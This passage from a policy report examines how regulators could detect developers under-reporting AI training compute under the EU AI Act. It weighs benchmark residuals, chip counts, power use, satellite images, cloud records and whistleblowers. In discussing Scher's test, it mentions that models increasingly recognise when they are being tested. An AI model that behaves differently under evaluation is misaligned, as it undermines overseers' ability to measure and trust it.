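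These calculations hold only if the errors are independent, and they often aren't. An outsider who doesn't know the number of tokens may estimate it from the model's size, using a rule of thumb for how much data such a model needs. If the size estimate is too low by a factor of 2, the token estimate will be too, and the compute estimate will be too low by a factor of 4. A developer that wants to hide compute can cause the same problem by understating both the model's size and the number of tokens.

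### Which cases outside estimates can settle

The table applies Epoch AI's intervals to seven models. Epoch AI assigned the grades for the last four. The first three would count as "Confident" under its rules, because their developers published the inputs.

| Model | Estimate in FLOP | Grade | 90% range | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10^24 | Confident | 5.7 × 10^23 to 5.1 × 10^24 | No | No |
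| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Confident | 1.1 × 10^24 to 9.9 × 10^24 | No, but only just | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Confident | 1.3 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Open |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident | 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 | Open | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 5.8 × 10^23 to 5.8 × 10^25 | Open | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 2.1 × 10^24 to 2.0 × 10^27 | Open | Open |
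| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 1.6 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^28 | Yes | Open |

The grades are coarse, and an analyst who knows more about a particular model can often narrow its range. For example, an analyst could lower the top of Grok 4's range, because reaching it would have taken more than a million H100s running for a year. For DeepSeek-V3, a small change to the estimate alters the answer. Including the extra attention computation raises the top of the range to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the estimate no longer settles the question.

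Outside estimates can clear small models if the published inputs are honest. Alibaba would have had to train Qwen3-8B on more than 200 trillion tokens, about six times the reported number, for it to pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Outside estimates can also flag models so large that even the low end of a wide range exceeds the threshold. If the developer of such a model has not notified the Commission, the authority has good reason to ask why.

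These estimates are much less useful between those extremes, where many current models fall. Epoch AI's table puts at least eight open-weight models from 2025 and 2026 between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP, including models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and OpenAI. All are below the EU threshold on the best estimate, but all would be above it if the true figures were three times higher. That is no reason to suspect any of these developers, since a model of that size would look the same if its developer were honest.

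An estimate can also raise suspicion if it differs from the developer's declaration, but only if the gap is larger than the estimate's margin of error. In the previous section's example, an outsider estimated 1.5 × 10^25 and the developer declared 9 × 10^24. With an uncertainty of a factor of 2.7, the outsider's range would start at 5.6 × 10^24, so the declaration is well within it. A declaration of 2 × 10^24 would fall below the range.

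Inconsistent figures from the developer can be better evidence, because the auditor doesn't have to guess as much. Suppose a company reports 100 billion active parameters, 10 trillion tokens and 10 million H100 hours. The first two figures give 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would mean the chips ran at only 17% of their 16-bit peak. At a more normal 40%, they would have performed 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The company may have run its chips inefficiently, lost weeks to breakdowns or included failed experiments in the hours. It may also have trained on more than twice as much data as it reported. An auditor could start by asking for the job-scheduling logs for those hours.

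## Benchmark scores as a sign of unreported compute

A developer can keep its model's size, training data and chip hours secret, but if it sells access to the model, outsiders can test it. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, give them a score to compare with other models' scores. An unexpectedly high one could mean that the developer used more training compute than it declared. The reasoning has three premises:

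1. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher.
2. This model scores higher than its declared compute predicts.
3. Nothing else explains the difference.

Compute is probably missing from a developer's declaration if scores rise with compute, the model scores higher than its declared compute predicts, and other explanations have been ruled out. There is good evidence for the first condition, and an auditor can measure how far a model is above the prediction. Ruling out other explanations is much harder, because developers have many ways to raise a score without more training compute.

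### The capability residual

The capability residual is a model's measured capability minus the capability expected from its declared compute and release date:

Residual = measured capability − (k × log₁₀(declared compute) + b)

Here k is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, and b represents the quality of training methods at the time of release, which rises as developers learn to do more with the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the equation for expected capability to study algorithmic progress, not to check declarations.

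Rearranging the formula turns a residual into an amount of compute:

Implied compute = declared compute × 10^(residual / k)

If k is 12 percentage points, a model that scores 12 points above expectation appears to have used ten times its declared compute. A residual of 6 points implies about three times the declared compute, and a residual of 3 points implies about 1.8 times.

Small omissions therefore barely affect the score. The developer in the first section that used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 9 × 10^24 would have a residual of about 1 point. Epoch AI lists a standard deviation of about 3 points for Llama 3.1 405B's score on one widely used benchmark, so that residual would be too small to distinguish from noise. Benchmark scores can help find only developers that left out most of their compute.

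### How closely scores follow compute

The 12-point figure comes from Epoch AI's early-2025 analysis of GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Above 10^24 FLOP, accuracy rose by around 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. Below that, most models did little better than guessing. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the gain was around 17 points, but the trend was much noisier.

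These slopes are now out of date. The models dated from 2023 to early 2025, and some of the best ones, such as OpenAI's o1, were missing because Epoch AI had no compute estimate for them. Even in that period, newer models scored higher than older ones trained with the same compute.

Scores also can't keep rising by a fixed number of points per tenfold increase in compute near the top of a benchmark, because no model can score above 100%. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) handles this with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. It fits the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%, but a score of 90% only to 95%.

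The gain was smaller for large models, the ones an auditor cares about. Among major developers' models with above-median compute, the gain was 0.47, enough to go from 50% to 61%.

Compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, while 47% was specific to individual models. At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute, but this relies on rough compute figures for closed models. They put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 60 times Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 × 10^25. When they repeated the analysis without the most doubtful estimates, compute was still the main driver of progress at the frontier.

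GPT-4.5 also shows how a wrong compute figure can distort a residual. In the fit, it looks about 44 times less efficient relative to its developer's other models than Llama 2 70B does relative to Meta's. If Epoch AI's lower estimate is right, most of that apparent inefficiency comes from an error in the compute figure. Under-reporting compute would instead make a model look too efficient.

Models with accurate compute figures can also look too efficient. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers' models, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th, after adjusting for release date and developer. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about one in 18 models with accurate figures would appear to have used at least ten times its real compute.

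Correcting for differences in developers' efficiency can hide under-reporting. By one estimate, Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, so without a correction most of its models would look suspicious. But a developer that always declared a tenth of its compute would also look unusually efficient, and the correction would remove the evidence. If most developers under-reported by a similar factor, the expected score would already include the missing compute, and benchmark scores would not reveal the under-reporting.

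### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark distinguishes between models for only a short time. If it is too hard, every model scores near zero, and once models are good enough, they all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale, using the method of Ho and colleagues.

The method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

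Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. The slope (α) determines how quickly scores rise around that point. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' scores link their tests.

The index doesn't use training compute as an input, so an auditor can compare it with declared compute without circular reasoning. It now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, and Epoch AI drops any model with fewer than four scores. The index corrects for lucky guesses and known errors in the questions. Epoch AI set its arbitrary scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

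Ho and colleagues estimated how much compute adds to capability by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama. Models in the same generation share a training recipe, so most of the difference between them should come from compute. A tenfold increase in compute added about 0.39 units on the paper's original scale. The best available models improved by 0.55 units a year, so about eight months of ordinary progress at the frontier added as much capability as ten times the compute.

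That is roughly 10 points on the published index. Epoch AI gives o1-mini a 90% range of about 133 to 138, so measurement error alone could change the implied compute by a factor of about 3 across that range.

The index reduces a model's capability to one number, which is a simplification. Several of Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than the method predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. An auditor who used only the coding test might mistake specialisation for unreported compute. Conversely, a model trained for one narrow field might score poorly on the index despite a large training run.

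### Estimating compute from scores in practice

Epoch AI has used benchmark scores to look for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It searched leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the lowest-scoring models known to exceed that threshold. If a developer hadn't published enough to calculate a model's compute directly, Epoch AI estimated it from the scores. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve to models with known compute and found the amount of compute that matched the model's score. It then took the median across benchmarks.

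To test the method, it removed models with known compute from the data and estimated them as if they were new:

| Model | Known compute in FLOP | Estimate from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2-72B | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
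| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, which isn't bad for a method that needs no information from the developer. But of the five models below the EU threshold, two were estimated to be above it. An auditor who relied on these estimates would have flagged Meta and Alibaba even though both had declared the correct figure.

The test also used models from a fairly short period. Epoch AI left out Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because it came out later than the others, and algorithmic progress would have made the estimate of its compute too high. Epoch AI also excluded reasoning models, which do extra computation before they answer.

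### How algorithmic progress imitates missing compute

An auditor who ignores release dates when comparing benchmark scores can wrongly suspect a developer of hiding compute. In Epoch AI's data, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, scored 42% with 1.0 × 10^24. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, DeepSeek-V2 would seem to have used about 120 times as much compute as its published size and data imply. DeepSeek would have had to train it on around 950 trillion tokens instead of the 8.1 trillion it reported, which is not credible. GPT-4's compute is uncertain, but not by nearly enough to explain the discrepancy.

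The correction for release date depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and its model scores 12 points above a curve fitted to models released a year earlier. Without the correction, the implied compute is 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows the corrected estimate at three published rates of algorithmic progress. A rate of 6 means the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a sixth each year.

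| Annual rate | Time for algorithms alone to add 12 points | Implied compute after a one-year correction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 6 | 15 months | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 60 | 7 months | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

At the slowest rate, the developer seems to have used more than three times the compute it declared. At a rate of 6, it seems to have used 1.7 times what it declared, which is within the average error of estimates based on benchmark scores. At a rate of 60, the model performs worse than expected for its declared compute, so its scores give no sign of unreported compute.

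The rates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers pre-training between 2012 and 2023 and leaves out later improvements in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective between their first and last periods, or about 3.5 times a year, but they excluded reasoning models.

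Ho and colleagues estimated 6 from models at the frontier of capability, and their estimate includes the effects of work done after pre-training. Their plausible range runs from 1 to 50, mostly because they aren't sure how much extra compute improves capability. If compute contributes less, algorithms must account for more of the improvement. Using only the Llama 2 models to measure the effect of compute gives a rate of 4, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20.

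The figure of 60 instead measures how quickly the compute needed to match a given capability falls once some model has reached it. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the weighted average across capability levels is about 60-fold a year, and the median is 16-fold. Catching up is easier than leading because followers can copy methods and train on the leader's outputs. The calculation also picks the model that used the least compute at each level, so it tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated. If a developer under-reported its compute, its model could be selected, and the missing compute would then count as algorithmic progress.

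The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some of the most important innovations help large runs much more than small ones. A decade of progress might have made training only 20 times as efficient at 10^16 FLOP, while the paper's estimate for larger scales is in the thousands. An auditor therefore can't safely apply a rate measured on small models to a run of 10^25 FLOP.

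For a model near the EU threshold, the catch-up rate is probably the most relevant, since such models are now well behind the frontier and their developers can learn from stronger ones. This makes the auditor's job harder, because that rate can also account for the largest residuals without any unreported compute. The developer of a frontier model has no stronger models to learn from, so the rate of 6 makes more sense there, but few comparable models have known compute.

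### Other causes of a high score

Distillation can legally produce a large residual. Epoch AI notes that Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, so Flash's capability partly reflects Pro's training. The September 2024 version of Flash scored 49% on GPQA Diamond, the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o. An auditor would be right that more compute contributed to such a model than its own training run used, but the EU's rules don't count the teacher's training. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of algorithmic progress for a similar reason. An auditor can't easily do that, because developers often don't say which of their models are distilled.

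Better data can have a similar effect. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which specialised data sets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would. That is an extreme figure for specialised tasks, and it shouldn't carry over to a broad range of benchmarks. But if a model does well in only one subject, targeted data is a more likely explanation than a secret training run.

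Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question after training. It doesn't count as training compute, but it can raise scores a lot. Goemans and colleagues describe a technique that repeatedly uses a model's own candidate answers. With it, a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

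Reasoning models have also made older comparisons less useful. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Some of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which counts toward training compute, and some from longer answers, which don't. The score alone doesn't show how much is due to each.

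A model's score also depends on the software around it, called a "harness", which gives the model its task, passes on its actions and manages its memory. Suppose a model scores 50% on a benchmark with a standard harness and 65% with one its developer designed for it. The second harness has added 15 points without any additional training. If an auditor compared the higher score with other models' results on the standard harness, and assumed that each tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points, they would estimate that the developer had used about 18 times as much compute as it really did.

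Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in the training data, so the model can recall answers instead of working them out. Suppose a model can work out the answers to half of a benchmark's questions and has memorised the answers to a random quarter of all the questions. Its score rises from 50% to 62.5%, about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have added on GPQA Diamond in early 2025. Contamination can be accidental, since benchmark questions circulate on the internet. A developer can also raise a model's score by training it specifically for the kind of question in a benchmark, without using the actual questions.

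False reporting of scores seems to be a smaller problem, at least on one benchmark. Epoch AI (2025) found that developers accurately reported GPQA Diamond scores for recent models, though accurate scores don't show how the models achieved them.

Saturated benchmarks cause the opposite error. At the rate Mertens and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro, a tenfold increase in compute would add less than 3 points to a score of 95%. A developer could then hide most of its compute without scoring noticeably higher than its reported compute predicts. Mistakes in the benchmark can also lower the highest achievable score. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's three easier tiers, so a perfect model would have scored well below 100% if nobody had corrected for them.

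An auditor can test for some of these causes by limiting the length of answers, using the same harness for every model and writing new questions. If the residual disappears, there was probably no missing compute. Distillation and better data make the model more capable in any test, so to distinguish them from a larger training run, the auditor needs to know how the developer trained the model.

### Scher's test for unexplained capability gains

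*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes testing models for "unexplained capability gains". The proposal is one of 28 ways to verify an international agreement that would halt the development of artificial superintelligence until it could be done safely, and it isn't designed for compute thresholds. The agreement would restrict both computing power and AI research, so models should stop improving. If independent testers found that a developer's models had become more capable, they would have reason to suspect the developer of breaking at least one of the restrictions.

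Under such an agreement, better algorithms would be almost as suspicious as more compute, because the agreement would also restrict the research behind them. The EU's AI Act leaves developers free to improve their algorithms, and everyone expects them to, so the same test would provide much weaker evidence of unreported compute.

Even for a halt, Scher doesn't put much weight on it. He ranks his proposals by priority within each group, and this one is eleventh of twelve for monitoring declared organisations. He thinks it would be useful when inspectors can't see much of how developers build their models. But inspectors would still need access to the models themselves, so it couldn't detect a completely secret project. He adds that researchers can't reliably predict a model's capabilities from what went into it, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. He concludes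 that measured performance isn't definitive evidence and can only "indicate a need for further investigation".

Ho and colleagues came to a similar view about a related test, which looks for sudden accelerations in AI progress across the field. They tried it on artificial data in which they knew whether an acceleration had occurred. When none had, the test still reported one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it alongside other evidence to flag cases for further investigation. A test of a single developer has fewer data points, so there's little reason to expect it to be more reliable.

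### Which benchmarks would suit screening

An auditor should choose benchmarks on which models near the threshold score perhaps between 20% and 80%, because compute has a visible effect on scores in that range. As models improve, the auditor needs to move to harder tests and run older models on them too for comparison.

Broad tests are better than narrow ones, and mathematics is a particularly poor choice. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on MATH Level 5, the gap in efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from a factor of 41 to 186, probably because some developers train specifically for mathematics. Assuming a bell curve, as before, about one in eight models with honestly reported compute would appear to have used at least ten times its real compute, compared with one in 18 on MMLU-Pro.

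The test questions should be new and private, and the auditor should run the tests itself under fixed conditions, with no outside tools and a limit on answer length. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead uses each model's highest score across settings, because Epoch AI wants to measure the upper end of what the model can do. For screening, a score obtained under the same conditions for every model is more useful, even if it is lower. The index could still help auditors choose which developers to test.

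Questions about obscure facts, answered without web access, are promising because thinking for longer doesn't help a model recall something it never learned. Epoch AI's index already includes one factual test, SimpleQA Verified. But factual knowledge may reflect a model's total number of parameters more than its training compute, so an auditor would need to combine these questions with tests of reasoning.

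The hardest requirement is a good set of reference models with known compute, similar release dates and, ideally, similar training methods. Most would have to be open models, because so few recent closed models have compute figures. An auditor could improve the set by using its powers to collect training records from a few large developers and checking them carefully. It could then compare other models with ones whose compute it had verified, instead of relying on unaudited figures.

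## Chips, electricity, money and insiders as signs of unreported training

Benchmark tests only work on models that outsiders can use. Training takes chips, electricity, money and staff, which leave traces even if the developer never releases the model. An auditor can use these traces to investigate whether the developer has enough chips to have passed the threshold, whether it used them for training, and whether it has chips that nobody outside the company knows about.

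*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the problem in much the same way: checking a developer's declared uses of chips, finding undeclared uses of known data centres, and finding hidden data centres. Public evidence is strongest on how many chips a developer has and much weaker on how it uses them.

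### How many chips the largest developers have

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (September 2026) estimates the computing capacity available to five developers at the end of 2025. It measures capacity in H100 equivalents, converting other chips by their 8-bit speed. The figures include chips a developer rents and exclude chips its parent company uses for other business or rents to others.

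| Developer | Main evidence | H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts of power | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | Estimates of the chips Google owns | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | OpenAI's memo to investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Estimates of the chips Meta owns | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
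| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Company statements about its Memphis data centres | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |

Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's chips match the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded, and divides the power by what each model draws in a server. For Google and Meta, the hard part is working out who inside the company uses the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab uses between 33% and 80% of Meta's working chips, a range it calls "vibe-sy". Much of the rest goes to recommending posts and advertisements. The SpaceXAI range is the narrowest because SpaceX, now a listed company, has published a lot about its sites.

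These fleets are far larger than a developer needs to pass the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In 2024 xAI rented 20,000 H100s from Oracle to train its Grok 2 model. At 40% utilisation, that many chips perform about 7.9 × 10^18 operations per second and pass the threshold in about 15 days. The smallest fleet in the table is more than 30 times as large, and 1% of that fleet could pass the threshold in about 46 days.

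So all five developers have enough capacity for an unreported training run, as does any smaller company that can rent 20,000 chips for two weeks, but capacity alone doesn't show that any of them did one. It is more useful for ruling companies out. A company that never had more than 500 H100s would have needed about 19 months to reach 10^25 FLOP.

Developers also use their chips for many things besides large training runs. About half of OpenAI's spending on compute in 2025 went on research and development, according to Epoch AI. Epoch doesn't model how heavily any developer used its chips. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models in late 2024, but the largest training run it disclosed the following year used 32,000.

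The estimates can't rule out hidden capacity either. Even for SpaceXAI, Epoch AI allows for between 30,000 and 122,000 H100 equivalents at other sites and in rented clouds. The gap between those figures is more than four times the size of the 20,000-chip cluster.

### Electricity and heat

Scher and Thiergart (2024) calculate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts. At that rate, 20,000 need about 24. Utilities and grid operators can measure this power use, and a government could ask them for the readings. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest estimating the number of operations from a site's energy use. They haven't tested the idea, and they warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

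The main innocent explanation is that the chips were being used to answer customers' questions, which also takes electricity. For a developer of OpenAI's size, the 24 megawatts would be a little over 1% of its total, well within the normal variation of a commercial service. A small developer would find that much power use harder to explain, but an auditor would first have to know which building to look at. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. They also cite a trend in which chips perform about 1.6 times as many operations per watt each year. If it continues, a run of 10^25 FLOP will need about three-quarters less electricity in three years.

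SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises thermal satellite images that show when a data centre starts running. The claim comes from the company selling the images, but the start date would be useful to an auditor, because a site that started in November can't have contributed to a training run that ended in October. Thermal images can't distinguish training from other work that keeps the chips busy.

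### Satellite images

Anyone can buy ordinary satellite images, and some are free. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested them on two sites. The builder of the first, in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel did not appear to be nearing completion until August. The builder may have meant something else by "steel structures", but an auditor who relied on the announcement would have counted the site's capacity too early.

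The second site was Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis. Epoch AI had estimated its power at 200 to 500 megawatts from the number and type of cooling units, against a published figure of 300. That 2.5-fold range is useful for estimating a site's size but far too wide for checking a declaration, and a result from one site doesn't give an error rate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes its margins as "surprisingly narrow" when it combines images with permits and hardware specifications.

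Photographs can be very effective when they show something that can be counted and checked against a document. In 2025, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, where xAI's permits covered 15. Satellite images can also show turbines, but an auditor of training compute can't count chips from either kind of image because the chips are indoors.

The Federation of American Scientists found that satellite images are good for tracking construction but poor for finding unknown sites or monitoring finished ones. Its study focuses on data centres of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings. The 24-megawatt cluster that passes the EU threshold in 15 days is below that range. Epoch AI finds sites using satellite images, news reports and its own earlier research. This method works best when the owner wants publicity.

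An image also doesn't show who is using the chips. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of the first Colossus data centre from SpaceX, about 280,000 H100 equivalents. An auditor who still counted the data centre towards SpaceXAI would greatly overestimate SpaceXAI's compute and underestimate Anthropic's.

### Customs and sales records

Customs authorities record imports, and chip makers know whom they supply. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for places that import many more chips than their declared data centres need. This could help reveal hidden capacity, which the previous signals mostly can't. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres because fewer than 20 factories are needed to make AI chips, while hundreds of buildings could house the chips.

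Chips that seem to be missing may be in a warehouse. Epoch AI estimates that only about 69% of the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were running, and 74% of Meta's. It derived those percentages by assuming a delay of roughly six weeks to six months between sale and use, and notes that detailed evidence on the delay is lacking.

The buyer of the chips often isn't the developer, either. Cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so an auditor tracing chips through a sales ledger would end up at Microsoft or Amazon. European customs data would add little about clusters in Tennessee or Indiana.

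Even a nearly complete count of AI chips would leave enough unaccounted for to do a large training run. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s by the end of 2025. If investigators accounted for 99% of them, the remaining 1% would be enough for six clusters of 20,000 H100s each.

### Company accounts and payments

The 15-day run uses about 7 million chip-hours, which cost $14 million at $2 an hour. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, more than a thousand times as much, so nobody could find the run in its annual accounts. The same bill would be hard to miss in the accounts of a start-up that has raised $30 million.

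Anyone can read a listed company's accounts, while tax authorities and financial investigators can see more. The categories in public accounts are usually too broad to reveal unreported training. SpaceX disclosed that spending on "infrastructure" and "cloud computing" at its AI business rose by about $1.8 billion in 2025, but it didn't separate rented chips from buildings and networking equipment. Wasil and colleagues propose that banks report unusually large purchases of AI hardware, much as they already report suspicious transactions. Such a report would show that someone had paid for computing, but not whether it was for training, for serving customers or for a contract that hasn't started.

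Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI give some evidence of how accurately spending indicates capacity. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's capacity first from electricity, then from its cloud bill and the hourly price of chips. For the end of 2025, the spending estimate was 1.64 million H100 equivalents, only 6% below the electricity estimate. For the end of 2024, it was about a third higher.

The power and spending figures for Anthropic don't match. OpenAI's memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power as OpenAI, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% as large. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year or paid less for them, the two figures may count different things, or OpenAI may have misjudged Anthropic's capacity. None of these explanations would mean that Anthropic had hidden any training.

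### What cloud providers could report

When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider has records of who the customer is, which chips it reserved and for how long, and how much data moved between those chips. These records come closer to showing what the chips were used for than any of the evidence above.

They might also reveal structuring, which means dividing one training effort into parts so that each stays below a reporting threshold. The word comes from finance, where people split up large payments so that banks don't have to report them. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, a paper for the AI conference AAAI, propose a way to detect it. They make five assumptions:

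- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier training run.
- Providers can record the main features of each job without reading the customer's code or data.
- They check their customers' identities.
- They report large jobs to each other or to a central authority.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, because a model that takes much longer will be out of date.

The fourth assumption is only partly true today, and the method depends on it whenever a developer uses more than one provider.

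The method first sorts jobs by total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. A job that exceeds the limits on all three counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two is "potentially training". The limit on total operations has to be well below the legal threshold to catch training runs split into smaller jobs. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24.

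The method then adds up each customer's jobs. Jobs that ran one after another go into one total, and so do jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the total passes the legal threshold, the customer goes on a list for inspection. For example, six consecutive jobs of 2 × 10^24 FLOP are each well below the EU threshold, but together they come to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it. An honest customer that trained six unrelated models of that size in a row would also be listed, because the method doesn't check whether one job continued the work of another.

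A second test lists any customer whose jobs run fast enough to reach the threshold within three or four years. It would flag many more honest customers, since only about 270 H100s at 40% utilisation can reach 10^25 FLOP in three years. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they reason that few companies can afford frontier training. That reasoning is more plausible at 10^26 FLOP, where the test would start at about 2,700 chips.

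Seferis and Fist support the method with reasoning alone and haven't tested it on real jobs. They say the available public records of cloud workloads aren't representative of frontier training. Their argument that disguise won't work is fairly convincing, since a developer can add activity to a job but can't remove the computation the training needs. They accept that the method would fail if developers learned to train large models in parts that hardly communicate. Experiments with this kind of training had reduced communication about 500-fold, but on models of at most a billion parameters, spread over four servers.

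The European Commission's guidelines count some compute that isn't technically training, such as compute used to generate private synthetic data. This would look like serving customers in a cloud provider's records. The method also needs a provider separate from the developer. Google, Meta and SpaceX own most of the chips their AI labs use, so each would be reporting on itself.

### Insiders

An employee may know about a training run, the chips it used and why it isn't in the declaration, and no other signal covers all three. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the AI Office's channel for people with inside knowledge of general-purpose model providers. They can report and answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox. The follow-up matters because a first report may be too vague to act on.

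When an insider's report has an innocent explanation, it is usually that the insider knew only some of the facts. An engineer might know that the company didn't include the compute for a large batch of synthetic data in its total, but not know that the company had published the data and so didn't need to count it. Some informants also have grudges.

Finance offers the best evidence that whistleblower programmes can work. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement. These successes don't show how many frauds went unreported, and there is no comparable record for training compute.

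Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes work, because that depends on how many people know about an undeclared run and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it. If 50 people know, there is a 64% chance that at least one will report it. If only ten know, the chance falls to 18%. Both figures assume that people decide independently. Colleagues who share the same loyalty or fear of being caught probably don't, which would make a report less likely.

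### How researchers rank these sources

Scher lists whistleblowers first and intelligence gathering second among ways to find covert projects, and says these would probably be the most effective. Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well. Three of the six main methods that Baker and colleagues recommend rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The other three rely on security features in chips or devices attached to them, which still need a lot of development. They list satellite images only as a "less robust" supplement. Wasil and colleagues would combine methods so that one covers the gaps in another, and don't name a single best method.

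These are informed judgements about agreements between states, and none is based on a trial. A regulator has legal powers over companies that a foreign government lacks, but it doesn't intercept communications or recruit spies. Scher and Thiergart think monitoring data centres may be enough for domestic rules, where the other side isn't a state determined to cheat.

Scher, writing about a ban on AI research, considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models took less than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity to develop. Nobody could find every cluster that small. The warning applies less strongly to compute thresholds, because eight H100s would need about a century to reach 10^25 FLOP. It still applies somewhat, because a hidden cluster of 5,000 H100s could pass 10^25 FLOP in about two months, using about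 as much power as 5,500 American homes.

For an authority like the AI Office, insiders look like the best source on hidden training runs, and cloud records look like the best way to check what insiders report. Getting those records may be awkward, because an Article 91 request goes to the developer and not to its cloud provider.

### When several signals agree

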